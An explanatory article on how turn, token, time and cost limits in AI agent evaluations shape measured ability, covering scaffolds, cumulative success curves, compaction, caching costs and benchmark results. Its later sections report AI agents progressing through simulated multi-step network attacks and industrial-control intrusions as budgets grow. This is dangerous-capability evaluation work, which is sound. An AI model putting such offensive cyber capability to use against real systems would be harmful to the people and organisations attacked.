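# Running AI agents without a turn limit: how iteration budgets shape measured ability

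## How an agent run works and what ends it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. To find out what a model can do, evaluators give the agent tools, a place to work and tasks with checkable outcomes, such as fixing a bug in a software repository. Its score is the share of tasks it completes. An agent may work on a task for five steps or five hundred, so something has to stop it, often a step limit that the evaluator sets in advance. Some evaluators have raised this limit several times over, and some run agents without one.

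How a run ends matters because a score counts only the work the agent completes before then. An agent that fails when it reaches a limit may have lacked the ability to do the task, or it may only have needed more time. Removing the limit does not fully resolve this uncertainty, because the agent then decides when it has finished and can misjudge it.

### One small task, turn by turn

Suppose a shop's code contains a function that should convert the text "1,200" to a number but returns 1, and the task is to fix it. The program around the model, which evaluators call the scaffold or harness, sends the model a prompt with the task statement and a description of its only tool, a command line. The model replies with a command that searches the repository for the function. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the transcript and sends the transcript back to the model. One turn consists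 of one model reply and the result of its action.

On the second turn, the agent prints the file and finds that the function cuts the text at the first comma. On the third, it rewrites the line so that the function drops the comma instead. On the fourth, it runs the function on "1,200" and gets 1200, and on the fifth it submits. The scaffold then scores the run with the hidden tests, which the agent never sees. If one of them uses "1,200,000" and the new line drops only the first comma, the run fails even though the agent's own check succeeded. The full record of the run, from the task statement to the end, is called the trajectory.

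Real scaffolds can be almost this simple. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, compares models inside mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. According to its package page, mini-SWE-agent keeps a completely linear history, adding each step to the end of the messages that the model receives at the next step. Other scaffolds do more work for each action. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one, Triframe, in which a single action takes many model calls. An adviser first suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions in parallel, and several more rate the proposals before the scaffold carries out the best one.

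### What can end the run

The run above ended because the agent submitted. In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2026) gave coding agents a tool for submitting, task_done, and tested them on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent submits by printing an agreed completion marker. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, lists only one other event that ends a run there: reaching the limit on steps or cost.

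*Setting Limits*, a page in the manual for Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers caps on turns, messages, tokens (words or pieces of words), money and time, which evaluators can combine. Inspect counts a turn each time the model generates a reply, while a message cap also counts the results that tools return. With one tool call per turn, a cap of 250 messages therefore stops the agent after roughly 125 turns. Time limits can apply to clock time or to working time, which leaves out most waiting for a busy model provider. A clock limit allows fewer turns when the provider is slow.

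The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, limits the length of a run even when the evaluator sets no limit. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window is full after 100 turns, so the run never reaches a cap of 250 turns unless the scaffold shortens the transcript.

Errors can also end a run, though scaffolds differ on which ones do. In mini-SWE-agent, a badly formatted reply or a command that takes too long only adds an error message to the transcript, and the loop continues. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, used the same scaffold but stopped the agent after three malformed replies in a row. They did not retry failed sessions, so agent errors and timeouts count against the score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, reran every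 trajectory in which a single model call hit a 90-minute timeout, so a stalled call did not necessarily lower the score.

### Who decides that the run is over

Evaluators combine these endings in different ways, three of which are useful to distinguish. In a capped run, the agent works until it submits or reaches the evaluator's limit. The cap has no direct effect on an agent that submits before reaching it.

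A self-terminated run ends when the agent declares itself finished. In Gao and Peng's baseline, which has no turn limit, a run ends only when the agent calls task_done. Three quarters of the runs with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet ended within 64 turns, and three quarters of those with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ended within 45. The agents submitted a patch (a set of code changes) for each of the 100 tasks, and between 25 and 38 of those patches were wrong, depending on the model. The agents stopped when they judged the work done, so their solve rates depend on that judgement as well as on their skill at fixing bugs.

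Forced continuation sends the agent back to work after it has declared itself finished. In McFadyen and colleagues' version, the scaffold responds to each submission by confirming only that it has saved the answer, then invites the agent to refine it or try something quite different. The agent may submit up to 999 times. The run ends when its tokens run out, or when a second language model finds three or more consecutive submissions equivalent, so the agent can still end the run by repeating itself. In another version, the scaffold reports whether each answer is correct and ends the run at the first correct one. A user with an unsolved problem could not provide that feedback. With these methods and very large token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues found substantial gains on several benchmarks.

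### What the score records at a cap

A cap of four turns would stop the agent in the price example after it had added the new line to the file and tested it, but before it had submitted.

When an agent stops for any reason, Ma and colleagues run the hidden tests on whatever file exists at the required path. Only a missing file fails automatically, so an unfinished run can still pass. Gao and Peng's scaffold records the patch when the agent calls task_done. They treat an agent that runs into an unannounced limit as having produced an empty patch, which fails even if the code on disk would have passed under Ma and colleagues' rule.

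When a run reaches a cap, UK AISI's software, Inspect, normally ends it without reporting an error and scores the output produced so far. According to its manual, that output will "nearly always" be incorrect. This is a reasonable expectation when the task asks for a final answer, but less so when the scorer inspects files that the agent has been improving throughout the run. If the capped agent is a helper that a main agent uses as a tool, Inspect tells the main agent about the limit and the run continues. An agent that knows how many turns remain has a chance to submit before reaching the limit.

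### Why turns do not measure cost

A turn cap looks like a spending limit, but it is a poor one. A typical scaffold resends the whole transcript at every turn. Let each turn add 2,000 tokens. The first turn then sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and so on, and the total input over N turns is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + N) = 1,000 × N × (N + 1).

For 50 turns this gives about 2.6 million tokens, and for 250 turns about 63 million. Five times as many turns take almost 25 times as many tokens. The last turn of the longer run sends half a million tokens by itself, about a fifth of everything that the 50-turn run used. (The model needs a large enough window to take that in, of course.)

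Measured runs are less regular than this, and a model that takes fewer turns can even take in more tokens. In Gao and Peng's baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 3,925 turns for the 100 tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet needed 5,704, yet Gemini took in 240 million tokens and Claude only 186 million. The order by cost was different again, with Claude at $585, Gemini at $408, and OpenAI's GPT 4.1 at $322, although GPT 4.1 took nearly as many turns as Claude. Most of Gemini's cost came from input, although Gao and Peng attribute it mainly to the model's wordy reasoning. At the prices they list, output tokens account for at most $65 of the $408.

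Compaction slows this growth. The scaffold replaces earlier turns with a summary, so a run can continue beyond the model's context window. McFadyen and colleagues do this whenever the transcript passes 130,000 tokens, which happens after about 65 turns in the example. If the summary takes up 10,000 tokens, the prompt grows again from that length, and later turns send an average of about 71,000 tokens each. A run of 250 turns then needs about 18 million input tokens, including the calls that write the summaries, compared with 63 million without compaction. After the first compaction, the total rises roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

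The saving from compaction carries a risk, because the agent loses any detail the summary leaves out unless it looks it up again. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents emits an event after each compaction, so an evaluator can check whether a failure followed one. Inspect does not count the summarising calls as turns, which is another reason the bill can rise when the turn count does not.

With prompt caching, the model provider stores the part of the transcript it has already processed and charges less when the next call repeats it. The number of tokens stays the same. An example price list in UK AISI's manual has Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2.00 per million ordinary input tokens, $2.50 for writing to the cache and $0.10 for reading from it. At those prices, the input for the 250-turn run costs about $125 without caching and about $7.50 if every repeated token comes from the cache. The 50-turn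 run drops from about $5 to 50 cents. Real savings will be smaller, partly because each compaction rewrites the start of the transcript, so the cached copy no longer matches.

The effect of a token cap therefore depends on whether it counts cached tokens. Inspect's default cap counts all of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmark tests, describes a cap of 2 million uncached tokens on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. With perfect caching, the 250-turn run in the example adds only half a million uncached tokens, well under Epoch's limit. A 2-million cap that counts every token would end the same run at turn 45.

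### Limits in use

Published limits vary widely and change over time. The code repository for *SWE-Bench Pro*, a set of longer software tasks from the company Scale AI, gives the original paper's limits as 50 turns and $2 per task. On Scale Labs' current *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, the greyed-out results keep the 50-turn limit and a cost cap, while all the others had a limit of 250 turns and no cost cap.

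Readers cannot infer the limit from the scaffold either, because mini-SWE-agent leaves its turn and cost limits to the evaluator. CooperBench, a benchmark for agents that work together, gives it 100 turns and $1 by default. AISBench's *SWE-Bench Pro User Guide* advises new users to keep 250 turns. EvalScope, another evaluation toolkit, also sets 250 turns in its version of the setup and limits each command to 60 seconds.

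Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, limits clock time. METR estimates how long a task an agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. It uses token budgets, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also mentions a time limit. A dash in the table means the source gives no such limit.

| Evaluation | Turns | Tokens or money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
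| SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard, Scale Labs | 250 | no cost cap | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, according to McFadyen and colleagues | – | – | clock limit |
| mini-SWE-agent in CooperBench | 100 | $1 | – |
| mini-SWE-agent on SWE-Bench Pro, AISBench | 250 | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, EvalScope | 250 | – | 60 s per command |
| SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI | – | 2 million uncached tokens | – |
| Comparison of scaffolds, METR | – | 8 million tokens (Claude Opus 4.5), 16 million (GPT-5); 32 million in one rerun | – |
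| Code reuse with mini-SWE-agent, Ma and colleagues | 120 commands | $5 | 2,400 s in all, 120 s per command |
| Code reuse with OpenCode, Ma and colleagues | none | none | 2,400 s in all |
| Forced continuation, McFadyen and colleagues | 999 submissions | 5 to 30 million tokens | 90 min per model call |

In the code-reuse study, an agent with no turn limit still had a time limit. Agents received a series of requirements for the same repository and started a fresh session for each, and the limits in the table applied to every session. (Ma and colleagues call each session a "turn", which is not how the word is used here.) OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, had no step or cost limit but had to stop after forty minutes, which allows 240 turns at ten seconds each. mini-SWE-agent had the same time limit, and would reach it before its cap of 120 commands if its turns averaged more than 20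 seconds. Ma and colleagues write in the main text that all configurations share the same budget, but according to the appendix they share only the time limit.

A token budget can end a run sooner than a turn limit would. METR lists no turn cap for Claude Opus 4.5, only a budget of 8 million tokens. If that budget counts tokens again each time the agent resends them, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, an agent without compaction uses it up on turn 89, well before the 250 turns that SWE-Bench Pro allows.

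## Why evaluators raise or remove the limit

Evaluators raise or remove the turn limit to find out whether an agent that reached it would have finished with more turns. An agent stopped at turn 89 might have finished on turn 120, or it might have continued for another thousand turns without progress.

This is part of elicitation, the effort to make a model show what it can do, so that a low score is not an artefact of the test. The case for long runs goes roughly as follows:

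1. The evaluator wants to know what the model can do, or what a person could get out of it.
2. Some agents that fail at the cap would succeed if they could continue.
3. The cap stops agents on long tasks more often than on short ones, so it hides the most demanding work.
4. People outside the test can spend more than the cap allows, and some of them have reason to.
5. A score at a low cap can therefore understate what the model would do in practice.

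How strong this case is depends mostly on how often a longer run rescues a failure, and on who would pay for one.

### Running the failures again

In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that hit a cap had lacked ability or budget. Their agents had to label millions of items, such as product listings, within ten hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counted double and cached input tokens at a tenth. That budget is far too small to ask the model about every item, so an agent has to build a labeling method that uses fewer tokens, such as a short program or a small trained model. The token cap ended 21 of the 60 runs. The team repeated those 21 with the same stated budget but did not stop agents that exceeded it.

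Claude Opus 5's average score for telling machine-written text from human writing rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect ranking earns 1. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol more than doubled its score for extracting product details, from 0.184 to 0.386 out of 1. But its score for judging whether a product matched a shopper's search rose only from 0.198 to 0.272, about half of what it scores when it judges items one at a time.

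Over all 60 runs, the number that fell clearly short of the model's item-by-item score went from 48 to 47. The cap had hidden a lot of ability in a few cases and very little in the others, and it was impossible to predict from Sol's two low scores which would rise more. The evidence is thin, since there were only two runs per model and task, and each repeat was a fresh attempt whose result depended partly on chance. Still, it suggests that a failure under a cap can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the cap hid it.

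Some of the agents may also have had enough tokens but used them poorly. All could check their remaining budget at any time, yet eight of the 21 had not delivered the required file when the cap stopped them. In one run, Sol planned in its reasoning to monitor the budget, then launched a script that soon used up the rest. Without a cap, agents are not penalized for this sort of mistake, which makes sense only if their users would tolerate it.

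According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, extra budget rarely changed results until recently, because models lost track of what they had done and recovered poorly from errors. Capping the budget therefore saved money and hid little of what models could do. UK AISI and the security company Irregular then tested models from before and during November 2025 on their private cyber tasks, and found that the recent ones could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets.

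*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a similar pattern in which performance levels off past some number of tokens in every release period, but the largest useful budget grows over time. A cap that was high enough for one generation of models can be too low for the next, which helps explain why evaluators have repeatedly raised their limits.

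### The cumulative success curve

An evaluator who sets one high cap can work out the score at every lower cap by recording when each run first succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues do this with a simple formula. For run i, let s be 1 if the agent ever submits a correct answer and 0 if it never does, and let κ be the number of tokens it has used when it first does so. The run's score at a budget of t tokens is then

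S_i(t) = s_i if t ≥ κ_i, and 0 otherwise.

The cumulative success curve is the average of these scores over all N runs:

S(t) = [S_1(t) + S_2(t) + … + S_N(t)] / N.

Suppose an evaluator runs a model ten times. Seven runs first succeed at 0.4, 0.9, 2, 3, 6, 12 and 40 million tokens, and three never succeed. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, only the first three successes count, so the model scores 30%. The same model scores 50% with a cap of 10 million and 70% with a cap of 50 million.

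At the 2.5-million-token cap, seven runs have failed. Four of them would succeed by 50 million tokens and three would not, but the evaluator cannot yet tell which. Statisticians call such observations censored. Similarly, when a medical trial ends with some patients still alive, the researchers know only that these patients survived at least that long. Here the evaluator knows only that each failed run needs more than 2.5 million tokens to succeed, if it succeeds at all. The success rate with unlimited tokens could therefore be anything from 30% to 100%. After 50 million tokens, the range narrows to 70% to 100%. McFadyen and colleagues call scores of this kind "budget-censored lower bounds".

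Runs stopped at a token limit still provide useful information. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues model how many tokens each task takes instead of counting every capped run simply as a failure. Their full evaluation needs five runs on each of 107 tasks with 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens. With only 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens, their statistical fits could distinguish successive model generations. They also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve, so short runs can distinguish two models without showing how far the newer one would get.

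The curve cannot fall, because a run that has succeeded counts as a success at every larger token budget. A rising curve is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the useful information is how steeply it rises and where it flattens. A run also counts as a success if the agent submits a correct answer and later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, in runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

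*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) calculates the curve differently, counting a run as a success at a simulated limit only if it succeeded and its total token use stayed within that limit. If an agent finds the answer at 0.9 million tokens but keeps checking until 3 million, then at a simulated limit of 2.5 million the run is a success under McFadyen and colleagues' rule but a failure under this one.

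Both methods assume that an agent with a small budget would have done exactly what the recorded agent did up to that point. *OpenRUA* (2026), which tests coding agents on controlling robots, cautions that its curves describe when the recorded runs succeed, not how agents would behave if told to work within each budget. METR (2026) makes the same point in a review of capability metrics, noting that a person who expects to work for a week will not spend the first day like someone who has only a day. It is unclear how much this matters for agents.

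A larger budget does not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports that one model gained almost nothing on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, when the budget rose from 2.5 to 5 million tokens. METR notes that the score at one fixed budget is enough for most purposes if scores reliably level off early. A cap can also help evaluators tell strong models apart. METR cites a UK AISI analysis in which success rates without a cap of 2.5 million tokens were too high to calculate how long a task the models could handle.

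A turn cap can also flatten the curve, so a flat curve does not prove that the model has reached its limit. In the earlier example, 50 turns use about 2.6 million tokens. If the evaluator allows 50 million tokens but keeps the 50-turn cap, no run gets past about 2.6 million, and the curve is flat from there on regardless of the model's ability. To measure the effect of a large token budget, the evaluator has to raise or remove the turn cap as well.

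### Why long tasks suffer most

If all tasks needed about the same number of tokens, a low cap would lower every model's score without favouring one kind of task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* presents evidence that they do not. For each task, the researchers found the fewest tokens that any agent in their data had used to solve it, then compared this with the time the task takes a skilled human. They had 211 software tasks from METR, with 20 models, and 78 of their own security puzzles, with 11 models. In both sets, the relationship roughly followed a power law,

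tokens = c × (human time)^b,

with a fitted exponent b of about 0.7 to 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a human ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about five times as many.

To see what this does to a cap, suppose that a one-hour task needs at least 2 million tokens. (That number is invented, but UK AISI puts hour-long tasks in the millions.)

| Human time | Tokens needed if b = 0.7 | Tokens needed if b = 1 |
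|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.8 million | 0.5 million |
| 1 hour | 2 million | 2 million |
| 5 hours | 6.2 million | 10 million |
| 20 hours | 16 million | 40 million |

With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, even the agent that uses the fewest tokens runs out on tasks longer than about 75 or 80 minutes, and typical agents run out on shorter ones. Failures are then concentrated in the longest tasks, which makes the model look unable to handle long work. For example, UK AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a network attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

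The exponent is uncertain. UK AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. Using about 1,000 times the tokens for 60 times the time would imply an exponent of about 1.7, but these figures are rough orders of magnitude, and the full analysis has not yet appeared. The exponent may also describe human time as a function of tokens, in which case a task ten times as long would need between 10 and 27 times the tokens.

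*Think Fast* (2026) reports a relationship in that second form. It compares frontier models by the length, in human time, of the questions they can answer without writing out their reasoning, and finds that ten times the human time goes with roughly 15 times the reasoning tokens. Because it compares across models and counts only reasoning tokens, it cannot establish the exponent for agents. The argument requires only that longer tasks need more tokens, which is true on any of these readings.

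UK AISI has tested the pattern only in software and security, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend. The graph omits tasks that no agent solved, so it probably underrepresents the longest and hardest work.

Human time is also a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The power law therefore can't be relied on to predict the budget for a particular task, but it can show whether a cap will lower scores on a benchmark's shorter or longer tasks.

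### What people outside the test can spend

Coding agents in ordinary use often have no turn limit. OpenCode, for instance, had none in Ma and colleagues' study. A user whose agent stops too soon can also tell it to continue. If a test is meant to predict what such a user will get, a 50-turn cap adds a restriction the user does not face.

When evaluators test for dangerous abilities, they care more about the most determined user than the typical one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for AI must use elicitation methods that match both the model's expected use and the capabilities of people who might misuse it. Examples include adjusting test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task. A company that tests with a small compute budget would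 struggle to show that it had matched a well-funded attacker.

UK AISI illustrates the danger of a low limit with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but "might reach" 30% with 50 million, perhaps enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

They also leave open what the 5% means. If the model has a 5% chance on every attempt, a user could spend the same 50 million tokens on 25 short attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be

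1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 72%.

That is far better than the single long run. If the model instead always solves the same one task in twenty and never solves the others, 25 short attempts still give 5%, and only longer runs can help. A single average score cannot distinguish these cases, so anyone setting a risk threshold also needs results for individual tasks.

### RE-Bench and "adequate" labour

Researchers at METR argue more broadly, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* on the blog joelbkr, that many benchmarks do not let AI systems do an "adequate" amount of labour. They mean letting a system spend tokens until its performance stops improving or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a human would on the same task.

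The two definitions can lead to different budgets. Suppose a person would charge $300 for a job. If the agent stops improving after spending $20, then $20 is adequate under the first definition and there is no reason to spend more. If it is still improving at $300, the run should continue under the first definition but stop at about that point under the second.

Evaluators' main example is RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine learning research problems. The researchers thought these problems were far too hard for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5. Early graphs showed scores rising as the models did more work, and the researchers expected the scores to level off soon. As they collected more data, the scores kept rising.

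This is good evidence that more total work raises the score, but weaker evidence for letting one run continue. The graph counts separate attempts, and joelbkr acknowledges in a footnote that a single attempt usually levels off. The proposed solution is a scaffold that makes many attempts in sequence and keeps the best one. That works on RE-Bench because the agent can usually see its score as it works. An agent fixing the price function from the earlier example would have no score to check, so after ten attempts it might have ten different patches and no reliable way to choose between them.

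A commenter on the post raises another problem, which is that picking the best of many attempts should bring logarithmic returns at best. If going from one attempt to ten adds some amount to the score, adding the same amount again takes a hundred attempts. On a graph with a logarithmic axis, the lines can stay straight even though each equal gain takes ten times as many attempts as the last.

The METR researchers also mention WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Its creator estimates that each would probably take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labour, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run. The researchers expect recent models to do much better with spending comparable to the cost of human labour, which is plausible but still a prediction. Raising the limit would not by itself help agents that stop before reaching it, as they often do on PostTrainBench.

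### Would anyone pay for it?

Even with a very high limit, a single attempt at a task costs fairly little, so real users could pay for one. At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs of 1,000 turns averaged from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. These sums are trivial for an attacker with a valuable target. Evaluators pay more because a reliable score needs many tasks and repeated runs. At $10 a run, the evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks would cost $5,350.

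Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that using more tokens on longer tasks does not necessarily make an agent less cost-effective, because people also charge more for longer jobs. If an agent costs 5% as much as a person on a one-hour task and its token use grows in proportion to human time, a 20-hour task costs 20 times as much but still 5% of what the person would charge. The author illustrates this with invented data and only suspects that most progress in 2025 followed this pattern. UK AISI's exponent, if it is close to 1, is also consistent with it.

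Prices per token are also falling, so an attempt that only a well-funded group can afford today may soon be within reach of many others. But METR, drawing on work by Gundlach and colleagues, notes that although a fixed level of ability becomes much cheaper over time, reaching the best available performance keeps requiring more money.

Someone who wants a small bug fixed for a dollar learns little from a model's score at 50 million tokens. Scores at small token budgets are a better guide for such routine work. They also matter for some safety questions because, as McFadyen and colleagues observe, they indicate what people with few resources could do with the model.

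The objection also holds where extra compute brings poor returns. Redwood Research suggests that in some domains, especially those where answers are easy to check, eight times the compute might let an agent complete tasks only twice as long. The agent's cost relative to a person's then quadruples each time task length doubles. An agent that starts at 1% of the human cost reaches 64% after three doublings and 256% after four. At that point most users would hire the person, although an attacker who cannot find a willing expert might still pay for the agent.

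## How much measured ability rises with longer runs

Longer runs raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. In some tests of security and mathematics, agents with a large token budget solve problems they never solve with a small one. On a set of hard medical questions, a budget hundreds of times the usual size adds less than one point. The gain also depends on the starting budget, because most scores rise quickly at first and then more slowly.

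### Security tasks

Some of the strongest evidence comes from the experiment by UK AISI and Irregular described earlier. Each organisation ran a selection of its private security tasks, using compaction. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That is only about six tasks if the selection was about the size of the 71-puzzle set that UK AISI's researchers used in later work. UK AISI says its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to establish the true success rates, so the exact relationship between budget and success rate is uncertain.

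The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. Equal gains therefore took more and more tokens, as they do with repeated attempts.

Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones. Both groups ran in the same type of scaffold, so AISI concludes that the ability to use a long run depends on the model, although it can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

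A few extra points can greatly increase the length of task a model seems able to handle. UK AISI estimated the time horizons of several models on its security puzzles. A time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. These figures come from a statistical curve and cover only security puzzles.

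Longer attacks show a similar pattern. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks in a long sequence of steps. One is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network mentioned earlier, and the other is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no levelling off.

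The 59% is almost certainly a relative gain. With 10 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps. A gain of 59 percentage points would add 19 steps and bring the average to nearly 29, but the best single run by any model reached only 22. A relative gain of 59% would bring the average to about 15.6.

Better models added more than that. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average rose over eighteen months from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

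Later models finished the 32-step attack, but always used at least 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues had results for five models on this range with up to 100 million tokens, and three of them were still improving at the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low score, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the attack.

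### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

Security may be unusually favourable to long runs, so the same question needs an answer for other kinds of work. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They used five benchmarks:

- SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which test software work
- FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems whose answers a program can check
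- Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert-level questions from many academic subjects
- the hard part of HealthBench, in which a second language model grades medical advice against criteria written by physicians

They also reused UK AISI's results for its 71 security puzzles and for The Last Ones, which makes seven benchmarks in all.

Every model in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, with the forced continuation described earlier. Each model attempted every task five times without feedback and five times with a message reporting the result after each submission. Security results are available only for runs with feedback.

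The researchers measured the gain from a larger budget against each benchmark's usual budget. For three benchmarks, this was the published token limit. SWE-Bench Pro limits turns and Terminal-Bench limits time, so for these two they counted how many tokens their own agents had used by the time the published limit would have stopped them. The table gives the average gain across the six models, with both kinds of feedback combined.

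| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (hard) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores rose by 0.3 points on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but the token budget grew 625-fold on HealthBench and less than doubled on SWE-Bench Pro. The HealthBench result is therefore good evidence that more tokens do not help with this scaffold and grader, while the SWE-Bench Pro result shows only that little remains to be gained after 16 million tokens.

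The two large gains are also less certain than they look. Both are averages with a spread of more than 10 points across models, so some models gained far more than others. The FrontierMath subset has only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. These problems are public, so newer models may also have seen some of them in training.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 15.5 points with longer runs when agents were told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they were not. The smaller gain is the better guide for unsolved problems.

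### Two estimates for software work

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the software benchmarks Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same two benchmarks. The results are compatible because the two studies started from different budgets and probably reported gains in different units.

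UK AISI doesn't state the unit of its 25% gain for software, but it is probably a relative gain rather than percentage points. UK AISI also reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens, and that gain must be relative. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 11.9 points on the same benchmark between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Since a cumulative success curve cannot fall, the gain between 1 million and 5 million tokens cannot be more than 11.9 points.

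This makes it possible to compare the two estimates on Terminal-Bench. With 10 million tokens, the six models solved 65.7% of the tasks on average. If that is 25% better than their result with 1 million, they solved about 52.6% with the smaller budget, and the rise is about 13 points. Only 1.3 of those points came after 7.3 million tokens. (UK AISI's 25% covers both software benchmarks together, so this is a rough calculation.)

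The figure an evaluator should use depends on the limit under which the score was measured. The 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench correspond to a 3.3-hour time limit, the longest for any task, while the median limit is 15 minutes. At the lower end of the published limits, agents had used only 932,000 tokens. The gain of 1.3 points therefore understates what longer runs could add to many published Terminal-Bench scores.

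The current SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard allows 250 turns, which corresponds to 16 million tokens, so longer runs should raise its scores only a little. Scores from the period of the original 50-turn limit, which came to only 473,000 tokens, could rise a good deal.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

An average score can rise because a model solves new tasks, solves familiar ones more consistently, or needs fewer tokens and so finishes within the limit more often. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately when they compare generations of models. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve them.

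Suppose two models attempt four tasks, with five runs on each.

| Task | Successes, older model | Successes, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The older model succeeds in 8 of its 20 runs, or 40%. It reaches two of the four tasks, A and B, and succeeds in 7 of the 10 runs on them, so its reach is 50% and its reliability 70%. Its single success on task C does not count towards either figure. The newer model succeeds in 12 runs, or 60%. It reaches three tasks and succeeds in 12 of the 15 runs on them, so its reach is 75% and its reliability 80%.

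This table does not show efficiency, because efficiency does not affect the score when the cap is high. If the older model needs 2 million tokens for task A and the newer one needs 1 million, both solve it with a cap of 10 million tokens, but only the newer model solves it with a cap of 1.5 million.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks compared, which exclude The Last Ones because it is a single task. Reach increased most on FrontierMath and the security puzzles and least on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, but newer models did not clearly use fewer tokens on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

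Newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens, and this could hide real efficiency gains on easier tasks. The researchers therefore repeated the efficiency comparison using only tasks that every model could solve, and found much the same pattern.

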